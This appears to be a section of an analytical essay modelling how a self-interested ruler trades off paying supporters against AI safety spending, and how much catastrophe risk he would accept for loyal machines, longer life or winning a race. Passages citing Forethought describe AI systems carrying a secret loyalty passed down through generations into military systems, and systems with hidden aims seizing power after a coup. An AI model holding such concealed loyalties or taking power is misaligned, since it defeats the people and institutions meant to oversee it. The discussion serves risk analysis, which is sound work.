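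A ruler's choice between paying supporters and spending on AI safety depends mostly on how much danger the money would remove, and much less on how large each danger is. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% a year and the money still lowered it by only 0.1 percentage points, a ruler who expected to be killed if he lost power would value paying supporters almost ten times as highly as spending the money on safety. He could believe that AI was more dangerous than his army and still pay the army. He has long experience of what buys a general's loyalty, but nobody can tell him with much confidence how much a given sum would reduce the risk from AI.

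### How fear of a coup crowds out fear of catastrophe

A serious threat of a coup makes money spent on supporters more useful to a ruler. It also makes preventing a catastrophe less valuable to him, since a ruler who expects to be killed in a coup has less future to protect. Economists call this a problem of competing risks. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) notes that other risks to life can affect how much people would pay to reduce the risk from AI.

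Over a single year this second effect is small, because an 8% chance of death lowers the value of safety by only 8%. The effect grows if the catastrophe is further away. With the same 8% chance every year, a ruler has a 43% chance of still being in power after ten years. If removal means death, a catastrophe due in ten years threatens him less than half as much as an immediate one. If he can retire safely, it threatens him 89% as much, because he would probably be alive to suffer it even if he had lost power.

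As discussed in the first section, an AI catastrophe would kill a ruler even after he retired. This gives him a reason to care about the distant future only if he expects to retire.

Term limits have the opposite effect to a coup threat. An American president in his second term can't be elected again, so spending public money on voters does little to keep him in office. In the formula, a is close to zero, and even a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe would be worth more to him than that spending. He may still want to help his party or please his supporters, but he doesn't need to to survive.

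### How often rulers fall, and what happens to them

The best evidence for q and D comes from Archigos, a dataset that records how political leaders entered and left office and what happened to them afterwards. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) used an expanded record of this kind, covering 2,130 leaders in 164 countries from 1919 to 2003. It separated regular exits, such as retirements and election defeats, from irregular ones, such as coups, revolts and assassinations.

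In 10,938 yearly records, he counted 1,319 regular exits and roughly 500 irregular ones, or about 12 regular and 4 or 5 irregular for every 100 records. Another 177 leaders died naturally, killed themselves or retired because of illness.

What happened to leaders in the year after they left office depended heavily on how they left. Of those who left in a regular way, 8% suffered exile, prison or death. Of those who left in an irregular way, 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison, 18% were killed and 20% escaped punishment.

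We can use these figures to estimate D roughly. Suppose a ruler values a peaceful retirement at 80% of staying in power, exile at 40%, prison at 10% and death at nothing. If he expects an irregular exit, D is about 35% of V, and in the example above he would value paying supporters about seven times as highly as AI safety. If he expects a regular exit, D is about 75% of V, and he would value paying supporters about two and a half times as highly. The percentages for exile and prison are guesses, but moderate changes to them would still leave a large gap between the two cases.

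Dictatorships also differ in how much others can restrain the leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, classified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, and used Archigos to track what happened to their leaders. In a personalist regime, one man controls policy and appointments, whether or not he is a military officer, while in a military regime other officers can restrain the leader.

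| Type of autocracy | Yearly chance that the leader loses power | Share of ousted leaders who suffered exile, prison or death |
|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | About 5% | Between 37% and 69% |
| Dominant party | Slightly higher than in monarchies | 37% |
| Personalist | Lower than in military regimes | 69% |
| Military | About 16% to 20% | Between 37% and 69% |

The yearly chances of losing power leave out natural deaths and foreign invasions. The invented 8% is therefore reasonable for a fairly secure autocrat but much too low for a military ruler. At 18% a year, a military ruler would have a 14% chance of lasting ten years.

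By these figures, a party leader who takes all power for himself may make his eventual removal more dangerous for him. Personalist rulers lack a strong party or professional army that could protect them afterwards. Under the formula, he would then have more reason to spend on loyalty and less to spend on AI safety, unless his new powers also made him much harder to remove.

How a ruler came to power also helps predict the danger they face. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that between 1945 and 2015, 158 of the 308 leaders who took power irregularly (51.3%) also lost it irregularly, compared with 213 of the 1,472 who took power regularly (14.5%). Combining these shares with Goemans's punishment rates gives a leader who took power irregularly roughly a 45% chance of exile, prison or death after leaving office, compared with about 18% for one who took power regularly. These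 estimates are approximate because the two samples cover different years.

Elected leaders can also stay long enough to become hard to remove. According to an article in the Journal of Democracy, leaders who weakened democracy in their own countries spent nine years in office on average. Six of them, including Viktor Orbán, lost power by failing to win re-election, while the United States removed Nicolás Maduro. Foreign states rarely remove rulers, and Goemans counted 43 cases between 1919 and 2003. But a ruler who fears this has a reason to spend on air defences and bodyguards before AI safety.

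Rulers have taken very large risks to deal with threats from their own side. Goemans describes how Idi Amin began purging his inner circle in 1978 as Uganda's economy collapsed. Soldiers loyal to his vice-president rebelled, and some fled to Tanzania. Amin sent troops after them and started a war. He lost the war and was driven from power the next year. People at the time thought he had invaded mainly to deal with his own army.

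### What a safe retirement changes

Amin survived his defeat and ended up in a villa in Saudi Arabia. OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice* calls this sort of exile a "golden parachute". Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, and Haiti's Jean-Claude Duvalier went to the French Riviera. Exile has since become less dependable. Charles Taylor resigned as president of Liberia in 2003 and moved to Nigeria, which handed him over three years later. An international court then sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

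A ruler can sometimes arrange protection at home instead. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) argue in *Dealing with Dictators* that many transitions to democracy have given departing dictators credible guarantees, often by letting the old elite help design the new institutions. Augusto Pinochet left Chile's presidency in 1990 but remained head of the army for another eight years. His protection did not extend abroad, and British police arrested him in London in 1998.

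Figures from Geddes and colleagues suggest that a fallen ruler is safer under democracy than under a new autocracy. Among leaders of party-based autocracies, 36% avoided exile, prison and death when another autocracy took over, compared with 80% when a democracy did. For personalist rulers, the share rose only from 16% to 36%. Some of this difference may arise because rulers with good guarantees of safety are more willing to allow democracy.

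Elected leaders in rich countries usually have the safest retirements. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) reports that Bill and Hillary Clinton earned $140 million from speeches between 2007 and 2015. In sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, 23% of rulers deposed since the Cold War ended went into exile, around 8% went to prison and 5% were killed.

This gives elected leaders a reason, unrelated to their voters, to take AI risk seriously. They may lose office more often than dictators, but they lose much less when they do. Suppose a prime minister faces an election every four years with an even chance of defeat, or about 16% a year. If she can retire to a life worth 80% as much to her as power, and the money has the same effects as before, she values winning support only about twice as highly as safety, a ratio that has hardly changed even though her chance of removal has doubled.

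Threats to punish a dictator after he falls could make him less careful about AI, because a dictator who expects to be executed if he loses power will put nearly everything into keeping it. Such threats may deter other crimes, though, and that benefit may outweigh the added AI risk.

### How likely AI catastrophe is

Everything so far has assumed a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and a programme that cuts that chance by a tenth. Published estimates of the risk vary widely, and most cover periods much longer than a year.

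*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, collects several of the best-known estimates of AI risk. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 10% chance over the next century of an existential catastrophe from AI, by which he meant one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Joseph Carlsmith put the chance above 10% by 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate for human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%.

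The organisation AI Impacts repeated that survey in 2023 with more than 2,500 researchers. Jones reports medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and averages above 10%. Respondents were divided. According to DailyAI, between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. People who work on existential risk tend to give higher numbers. When 59 of them answered a survey in February 2026, their median for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and their average was 34%. They chose this work partly because they think the danger is large, so their answers don't represent expert opinion in general.

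Critics have also questioned the surveys of ordinary AI researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the viewpoint of people who expect doom. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people underestimate how robust its methods are because of misunderstandings. Shulman and Thornley themselves cite evidence that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording changed slightly. It seems safest to treat the numbers as evidence that many informed people take the risk seriously, and not as measurements of the risk.

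The timing of the risk matters as much as its total size. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year. If all of it fell within the decade in which AI became powerful enough to take control, it would be about 1% a year.

The table shows how this affects the ruler's choice. In each case, the safety programme removes one-tenth of that year's AI risk, paying supporters lowers his chance of removal from 8% to 7%, and a safe retirement is worth 80% as much to him as power. The last two columns show the value to him of paying supporters divided by the value of paying for safety, so he chooses safety when the figure is below 1.

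| Risk of AI catastrophe | Yearly risk | Ratio if removal means death | Ratio if he can retire safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over a century | 0.1% | 103 | 19 |
| 5% within a decade | 0.5% | 21 | 4 |
| 10% within a decade | 1.0% | 10 | 1.9 |
| 25% within a decade | 2.8% | 3.7 | 0.7 |

Only a ruler with a safe retirement and a high estimate of the near-term risk would choose safety here. But even a ruler who expected to die if he lost power would value a safety programme about as highly as paying his supporters if it removed all of a 1% yearly risk instead of a tenth of it. The ruler would act on his own estimate of the risk, and a later section covers how he would form it.

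### What his supporters would choose

The ruler's supporters would die in a catastrophe too, so they might prefer safety to cash. In the $1 billion example, each of his 1,000 supporters could receive $1 million. Suppose a supporter values his life and post together at $50 million. He would prefer a safety programme to the cash only if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. A reduction of 0.1 points would be worth $50,000 to him, and a reduction of 2.5 points would be worth $1.25 million.

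Ordinary voters would accept a much smaller reduction in risk. Jones notes that American agencies value a life at around $10 million, which would make a 0.1-point reduction in the risk of death worth $10,000 to each voter. If a ruler needed 10 million supporters, his $1 billion would give them only $100 each in cash. This large coalition would therefore value the programme at 100 times the cash, while a small coalition would reject it. Selectorate theory usually predicts this difference, and supporters' fear of death overturns the prediction only if the programme is very effective. Voters also have to believe that the programme works, and convincing them of that is harder than giving them a tax cut.

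Even supporters who want the programme may not ask for it. Suppose that dismissal would cost a supporter $40 million of his $50 million, with his life accounting for the rest. He would gain $250,000 if he persuaded the ruler to buy the 2.5-point programme instead of paying the bribe, but a 1% chance that the ruler would dismiss him for raising the matter would cost him $400,000 on average. He would do better to keep quiet, even if he were certain that the ruler would otherwise take his advice.

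This is the loyalty norm from the first section. Someone the ruler could replace with any of 10,000 others will be slow to tell him that his favourite AI project might kill them both.

All 1,000 supporters could raise the matter together, and the ruler could hardly dismiss them all. But first they would have to discuss it without him, and a private meeting of generals looks like a plot to a nervous ruler. Supporters should find it easier to speak up in a military or party regime where senior figures already have some power to restrain the leader. In a personalist regime, the ruler could mistake their silence for a lack of concern.

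### The ruler's stake and everyone else's

Shulman and Thornley ask how much the US government should spend to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, using the cost-benefit methods it already applies to road safety. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying if one occurred.

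Lowering the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives on average. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life is $7 million, which makes this benefit worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the country pays all the costs at the start and receives the benefit ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion in total, so the benefits would exceed the costs even without counting foreigners or future generations.

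The 0.1-point reduction is the weak point, because nobody has measured it. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that match ours in every way we know about, and claiming that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Their figures also cover three dangers together, and AI safety and governance accounts for at most about $10 billion of the cost.

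Jones considers AI alone and reaches a similar conclusion. Someone who values his life at $10 million would pay up to $100,000, more than a year's income per person in the United States, to avoid a 1% risk of death. During Covid-19, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income.

He then asks what share of income people should spend on safety each year if they care only about themselves. In his model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of how strongly the risk responds to spending, the size of the risk, and the value of the remaining years of life relative to a year's consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, that ratio is 1.8%. Across thousands of combinations of risk and effectiveness, the best share of national income to spend varied widely but averaged more than 8%, and in most cases it was at least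 1%. Spending nothing made sense mainly when the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

A ruler who thought only of himself could justify spending far less. The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk in Shulman and Thornley's calculation lowers his own chance of death by about 0.055 percentage points, the same as anyone else's. If he valued staying alive and in power at $10 billion, that would be worth $5.6 million to him, or $2.8 million after the same discounting. The measures cost up to $400 billion, so he would refuse to buy them with his own money, even though his citizens ought to want them.

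But a ruler spends mostly other people's money, so this comparison may understate his willingness to fund a programme. When he funds one, he gives up the best other use he could have made of the money. He loses very little if the money would otherwise sit in a reserve he doesn't need, but he loses some of his security if it would otherwise pay the army.

Self-preservation is therefore most likely to lead a ruler to take precautions that are cheap for the state. A large government could find the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI safety and governance over a decade without cutting anyone's salary. A programme on the scale Jones considers, at 1% of national income, would cost the United States close to $300 billion a year. A ruler could hardly pay for that without taking money from people whose support he needs, and his own fear of death would give him little reason to try.

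### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats V as fixed, although AI may change it. A ruler who expects AI to make him richer, healthier or impossible to overthrow has more to gain by staying in power, and he may accept a higher risk of catastrophe to get those benefits. The formula also assumes that he can reduce one danger without affecting the other. But restricting AI could anger generals who want new weapons, and building more of it could help him watch them.

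It also leaves out everything he cares about besides himself. Suppose he wants his children to survive, and they would be safe after a coup but not after an AI catastrophe. In the original example, a ruler who could retire safely would choose AI safety if he valued their survival slightly more than his own power. If removal meant death, he would have to value it about nine times as much. Concern for his children gives him less reason to choose AI safety if his enemies would kill them too, as they might in a dynasty.

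A ruler who cares about his legacy also has a reason to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to remember him. Ideology could make him more careful or less. If he believes that his movement must lead humanity for centuries, he needs humanity to survive, but he may also believe that the movement must build powerful AI before its rivals do.

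## How much risk the ruler would accept for what AI offers

People who fear death still agree to dangerous operations when they expect to gain enough, and a ruler could treat AI the same way.

### The threshold

Let V0 be the value of the ruler's prospects without advanced AI, and V1 their value with it if no catastrophe follows. Let p be the chance that building it causes a catastrophe, which would leave him with nothing. Building it is worth (1 − p)V1 to him on average, so he goes ahead when that exceeds V0, which means when

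p < 1 − V0/V1

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) derives the same condition for a whole society deciding whether to adopt AI. The ruler will accept a risk of up to 9% if AI improves his prospects by 10%, and up to 50% if it doubles them.

A ruler in a bad starting position will accept more risk, just as he would for a large prize. Suppose that certain, lasting power is worth 1 to a ruler, but he is likely to fall, so his prospects are worth only 0.6. If AI would secure his position and add a little more, so that V1 is 1.1, he will accept a risk of about 45%. A ruler who was already secure would accept only 9% for the same V1.

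These values measure the risk a ruler would accept, not amounts of money. Catastrophe counts as zero, so a ruler who values an outcome at twice his present prospects would accept a 50% chance of death to get it, which hardly anyone would do for a second palace.

If the ruler thinks there is an even chance that a promised 10% gain will never arrive, he should set V1 at 1.05, which lowers his threshold from 9% to just under 5%. If he is sure of the gain but expects to live comfortably under AI systems that have taken control, catastrophe is no longer worth zero to him. If he values that life at half his present prospects, his threshold rises from 9% to 17%.

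### Machines in place of supporters

For many autocrats, the largest benefit of AI would be freedom from the people who can remove them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy running, and that any of these people can refuse. A ruler would no longer need them if AI systems that surpassed human experts, and robots that could replace soldiers, obeyed him alone. He could even replace the allies who had helped him take full power.

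Loyal machines could shrink a ruler's winning coalition, selectorate theory's term for the supporters he needs to stay in power, almost to nothing. Suppose that removal would kill him, and that each year he has an 8% chance of being removed and a 3% chance of dying naturally. He can then expect about nine more years in power (1 divided by 0.11). If the machines cut his yearly chance of removal to 1%, he can expect 25. He would therefore build them at any risk of catastrophe below 64% (1 − 9.1/25).

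The risk he would accept depends heavily on what happens to him after removal. If he could retire safely to a life worth 80% as much per year as power, his prospects would already be worth 28.5 years in power, and the machines would raise them only to 31.7, so he would accept a risk of at most 10%. Patience also matters. If the ruler facing death values each year about 5% less than the year before, the highest risk he would accept falls from 64% to 44%.

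Machines could be cheap as well as loyal. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $1 an hour, 10,000 robots working around the clock would cost $88 million a year, less than the $100 million that the ruler in the first section paid his 1,000 supporters. Today's robots can't do a soldier's job, though, and Forethought stresses that the scenario needs AI far more capable than what existed when it was writing.

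The ruler might also be wrong about who the machines obey. Forethought warns that a company's chief executive could build systems with a secret loyalty to him, and that each generation of systems could pass this loyalty to the next until it reached the army's systems. A ruler who had dismissed his generals would then depend on one person he had overlooked instead of several hundred he could watch. Systems with hidden aims of their own would be worse. Forethought thinks a coup using them might succeed for a time, until the systems took power themselves. Giving AI command of the army and police therefore increases both V1 and p, because a loyal AI would need the same weapons as a disloyal one.

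His supporters can also see what he is doing. Generals who see robots arrive at the barracks know that their pay, and perhaps their lives, depend on stopping him before the robots work. If the change carried a 30% chance of an immediate fatal coup, the ruler's 25 expected years would fall to 17.5 and his threshold from 64% to 48%. The coalition might therefore limit the most dangerous uses of AI, even if its members care nothing about catastrophe. A careful ruler would automate slowly and start with surveillance, which helps him catch plotters before it threatens anyone's job.

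### Gambling for resurrection

A ruler on the edge of defeat has so little to lose that he may take almost any chance of recovery, which political scientists call gambling for resurrection. George Downs and David Rocke worked out the logic for war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). Citizens can't see everything their leader knows about a war, so they judge him by the result and remove him if he loses. The threat of removal discourages him from starting foolish wars, but it encourages him to keep fighting a war that is going badly. He will lose office if he makes peace and probably if he fights on, but fighting on gives him some chance of winning. Other people die in the extra fighting, and it doesn't add to his own punishment because he can lose office only once.

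Suppose a dictator has a 20% chance of winning a civil war, and putting an untested AI in charge of his forces would raise it to 60%. If defeat means death, he would accept up to a 67% risk of an AI catastrophe (1 − 0.2/0.6). If he could go into exile after a defeat, and valued exile half as much as power, his prospects would be worth 0.6 without the AI and 0.8 with it, so he would accept a risk of only 25% (1 − 0.6/0.8).

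In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans found this pattern in Germany during the First World War. He argues that its leaders expected revolution and punishment after even a modest defeat, so they had little to gain from a compromise peace. In early 1917, they began unrestricted submarine warfare even though they expected it to bring the United States into the war, which it did.

Alexandre Debs and Goemans later tested a general version in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010). In their model, a leader will concede more to avoid war if his hold on office depends less on the war's outcome and if losing office would hurt him less. The model successfully predicted which kinds of non-democracy got into wars. It also offers a reason why democracies seldom fight each other, since a war's outcome has relatively little effect on whether a democratic leader stays in office, and he can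 expect a decent life after leaving it.

War is still an imperfect guide to what a ruler would risk with AI. Kaiser Wilhelm II's generals gambled on war and lost, yet he lived in exile in the Netherlands for more than 22 years. Leaders who gamble on war can hope to survive defeat as he did, but they could not survive extinction, so a ruler might gamble on a war and still refuse to gamble on AI.

A desperate ruler also needs something that works quickly. A president who expects a coup next month can't train a new system in time, but he can remove the restrictions on one his country already has, or deploy it before engineers finish testing it. The danger is therefore greatest where a desperate ruler already controls very powerful AI.

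### An old ruler and a longer life

Even a ruler safe from a coup will age. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want superintelligence if they consider only the length and quality of their own lives. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will die of the disease without it.

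In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. Superintelligence either kills everyone at once or produces medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average, so launching it raises life expectancy if the risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom leaves out future generations, as would a ruler who cares only about himself. He also says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

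An older person would accept more risk for the same gain in years. If AI added only 20 years of life, a person with 40 years left would accept a risk of 33%. A ruler with 12 years left would accept 63%, because 20 years is a much larger gain relative to the time he has left.

The very high thresholds depend on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. When Bostrom discounts future years at 3% a year, the average person's threshold falls from 97% to about 44%. For the ruler with 12 years left, it would fall from 99% to about 73%. Bostrom also grants that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Someone who valued all years equally would be indifferent to that bet, so real people are more cautious than the model implies.

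Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner, and that comfortable, secure people should want it later. An ageing dictator is both old and comfortable, so these conclusions conflict for him. He may also have a grandchild he loves, which Bostrom notes might make an old person prefer to wait. Old age doesn't make everyone impatient. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström gives his age as 58 and calls the case for rushing ahead abhorrent in present circumstances.

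Bostrom worries that if the world could control when advanced AI is launched, it might postpone the launch forever, because the people in charge would always be healthy enough to wait. The current leaders of the major powers are too old to wait long. In October 2026, Xi Jinping is 73, Vladimir Putin is 74 and Donald Trump is 80.

At least two rulers have talked about living much longer. On 3 September 2025, as Xi and Putin walked to a military parade in Beijing, a microphone on the live broadcast picked up their conversation. Putin's interpreter said that repeated organ transplants might let people grow younger and perhaps even become immortal. Xi replied that, according to some predictions, people might live to 150 this century. Both men were 72. Putin later confirmed to reporters that they had discussed the subject. The exchange shows that longer life interests them, but it was small talk,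 and neither man mentioned AI or a risk he would take to live longer.

A secure ruler has more to gain from life-extending medicine than an endangered one, because medicine can't stop him from being overthrown and killed. Suppose AI would halve a ruler's 3% yearly chance of natural death. If he also has an 8% yearly chance of fatal removal, his total yearly risk drops from 11% to 9.5%, and he would accept up to a 14% chance of catastrophe to get it. If his chance of removal is only 1%, his total drops from 4% to 2.5%, and he would accept up to 38%. Protecting a ruler from coups therefore gives him less reason to gamble on AI for security but more reason to gamble on it for a longer life.

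But a ruler may not need superintelligence to live longer. Bostrom points out that if people expected good anti-ageing treatments soon from weaker AI or ordinary medicine, they could accept a much longer delay to superintelligence, perhaps of decades. A ruler who wants to reach 150 would have good reason to fund that research first.

### Why more wealth justifies little risk

Most public enthusiasm for AI concerns economic growth, which is a weak reason for a ruler to risk his life. Jones imagines that AI raises growth in consumption per person from 2% a year to 10%, but carries a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. He calculates the highest risk that society should accept, which depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

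| Risk aversion | Growth rises to 10% | Consumption becomes unlimited | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a coefficient close to 1, people keep gaining a lot from getting richer, so enormous risks are worth taking in Jones's model. Jones finds some of the model's results unappealing. With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result when the risk of extinction builds up as the economy grows. If the coefficient is above 1, society should tolerate very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

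The arithmetic for a coefficient of 2 shows why. In Jones's model, a year of life is then worth 7 − 1/c, where c is a person's consumption relative to the American average. A year is worth 6 to an average American, and would be worth 7 if he had unlimited consumption. If his consumption would otherwise stay the same, he should accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/7, or 14%, to get it. (The table shows 7.1% because Americans would also get richer without AI.) A year is already worth 6.99 to a ruler who consumes 100 times the average, so he should accept a risk of up to about 0.14%, or one in 700, for unlimited consumption.

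The last column of the table shows the exception. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, because a person cares about his total chance of dying, not whether cancer or AI kills him. Longer life also doesn't lose its value the way consumption does, because someone who already has every comfort still has only one lifetime to enjoy them in.

Extra power may not lose its value as quickly as extra consumption. A ruler with more houses than he can visit may still want another province, or a place in history above every earlier ruler. Rulers who took power by force may also be less averse to risk than the average citizen, since they accepted a substantial risk of death to get it. In slides from August 2025, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are like this too. Nobody has measured a dictator's risk aversion, so his past is probably the best guide. A ruler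 who waited 30 years for his party to promote him hasn't shown the same willingness to gamble with his life.

### What a ruler gains by waiting

The threshold assumes the ruler must build AI now or never. If research is making it safer, he can often do better by waiting. Each year he waits exposes him to his ordinary dangers but lowers the chance that AI will kill him when he launches it.

Bostrom's timing model balances the two. Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of death before the launch, m1 his chance after a successful one, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. He should launch when that risk has fallen to

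(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, an average person who starts with a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

The same formula applies to a ruler if we count fatal removal as a cause of death. Loyal machines would cut the endangered ruler's total risk of death from 11% a year to 4%. He would accept a 64% risk of catastrophe if he had to choose now or never, but if he can wait, he should launch when the risk has fallen to 33%. Starting from 50%, he waits about four years. A secure ruler with a 1% yearly chance of removal, which AI would reduce to zero, would accept a 25% risk of catastrophe if he had to choose now or never, but only 7% if he could wait. Also starting from 50%, he waits about 19 years.

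A short delay could help even the endangered ruler. Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after a superintelligent system becomes available, when engineers can study the system itself, and he often finds a pause of months or a few years best. If the system carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, the endangered ruler would benefit from waiting six months as long as the wait brought the risk below about 17.5%. He would refuse only if he expected a smaller reduction or had reason to expect a coup within those months.

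Safety research can also backfire when some actors accept more risk than others. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) points out that actors who mainly value their own survival face more background danger than humanity as a whole does, so they will take larger gambles. Binder's example is a government threatened by nuclear war. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe, so that even the endangered ruler won't build it. If researchers halve the risk to 35% and the ruler must decide at once, he will build it, and everyone's risk from the system will rise from zero to 35%.

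All of this assumes that the ruler decides when the AI is launched. If a rival state might launch first, he could lose the gains by waiting and still suffer the catastrophe. The next section discusses this possibility.

### Would he risk more than his people would?

If AI would improve everyone's prospects by the same proportion, a selfish ruler would accept the same maximum risk as his citizens, even though he ignores their deaths. The size of the population cancels out of Jones's condition for the same reason, since each additional person adds equally to both sides. Ignoring citizens' deaths did make the ruler spend too little on safety in the previous section, but that was because he pays for safety while other people get most of the benefit.

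The ruler will accept more risk than his people would when he keeps the gains and they share the danger. An ordinary citizen gains nothing from soldiers who obey only the ruler, so the citizen should accept no risk to get them. Suppose AI would double the value of one ruler's prospects and leave 50 million citizens as they were. He would accept up to a 50% risk of catastrophe, but someone who weighed all their lives equally would accept only about 1 in 50 million.

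The forum post *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that citizens would gain more than this. Past rulers often did terrible things because they were afraid, short of resources or badly informed, and a ruler with a loyal artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be none of these. The post predicts that most people with such security would become kinder over time, though it describes this view as unusual and the evidence as indirect. Unlike Olson's settled bandit, the ruler would no longer need his citizens' labour or taxes, so they would depend on his goodwill even if the post is right.

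When AI offers wealth, the order reverses. Jones notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI. On his figures, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a 29% risk for unlimited consumption, while the very rich ruler should accept 0.14%. An elected leader who needs the votes of people struggling to pay rent may therefore push harder for AI-driven growth than a dictator would, and take risks he wouldn't choose for himself.

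Elected leaders have less reason to gamble for permanent power. The prime minister in the previous section has a 16% yearly chance of losing office, and each year of safe retirement is worth 80% as much to her as a year in power. If she also has a 3% yearly chance of natural death, her prospects are worth 27.7 years in power. If she used AI to seize control of the state, she would probably give up that retirement, since a failed dictator can't expect a comfortable old age. With even a 1% yearly chance of removal, she could then expect just 25 years in power, so she would be worse off even if AI carried no risk of catastrophe. The gamble would make sense if AI made her impossible to remove, and she would then accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 17%.

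She would also have to get past courts, legislators and officers who could refuse to help. Forethought recommends strengthening these obstacles before AI can replace them, for example by buying military AI from several suppliers and letting no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. Such rules protect against catastrophe even if no one fears it, because a leader who can't turn military AI into a private army has less to gain from rushing to build it. In a dictatorship, only the supporters whom AI would replace are in a position to insist on these rules.

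## What changes when a rival state may cause the catastrophe

A ruler who is willing to wait for safer AI may have a rival who isn't. Suppose his programme and the rival's each carry a 4% risk of catastrophe, and the two risks are independent. The chance that both programmes avoid catastrophe is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, so the total risk is 7.84%. If he stops his programme, the risk falls to 4%. But if his programme carries a 1% risk and the rival's carries 20%, stopping lowers the total only from 20.8% to 20%. He would be in almost as much danger as before, and he might also lose the contest for power.

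His decision depends on how much worse off he would be if he lost that contest. If the rival will finish either way, the ruler in the first case should stop only if losing would reduce the value of his prospects by less than 4%, and the ruler in the second case only if it would reduce it by less than 1%. The rival's risk doesn't affect this comparison, because he faces it whether or not he stops. A ruler may therefore have little reason to give up his own AI even if he is terrified of a rival's.

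Stopping could even put him in more danger. Suppose that only the first state to finish deploys its system, and that both are equally likely to finish first. In the second case, where the more careful ruler's system carries a 1% risk and his rival's carries 20%, the total risk is the average, 10.5%. If the more careful ruler drops out, it rises to 20%. A ruler who trusts his own engineers more than his rival's can therefore tell himself that he is racing to stay alive, and his rival may reason the same way.

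### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

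A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a selfish ruler, e measures what he would personally lose if the rival won. A dictator who expects the victor to hang him has an enmity close to 1, while a prime minister who expects a comfortable retirement either way has an enmity close to 0, even if her country hates the rival just as much.

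Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams make the cut. They keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster.

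With n teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The table gives the results when μ is 1.

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |

Adding teams raises the risk because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own lack of precautions. Enmity between teams raises it by making victory more valuable. A higher μ lowers the risk because skill then matters more to the result than cutting corners does.

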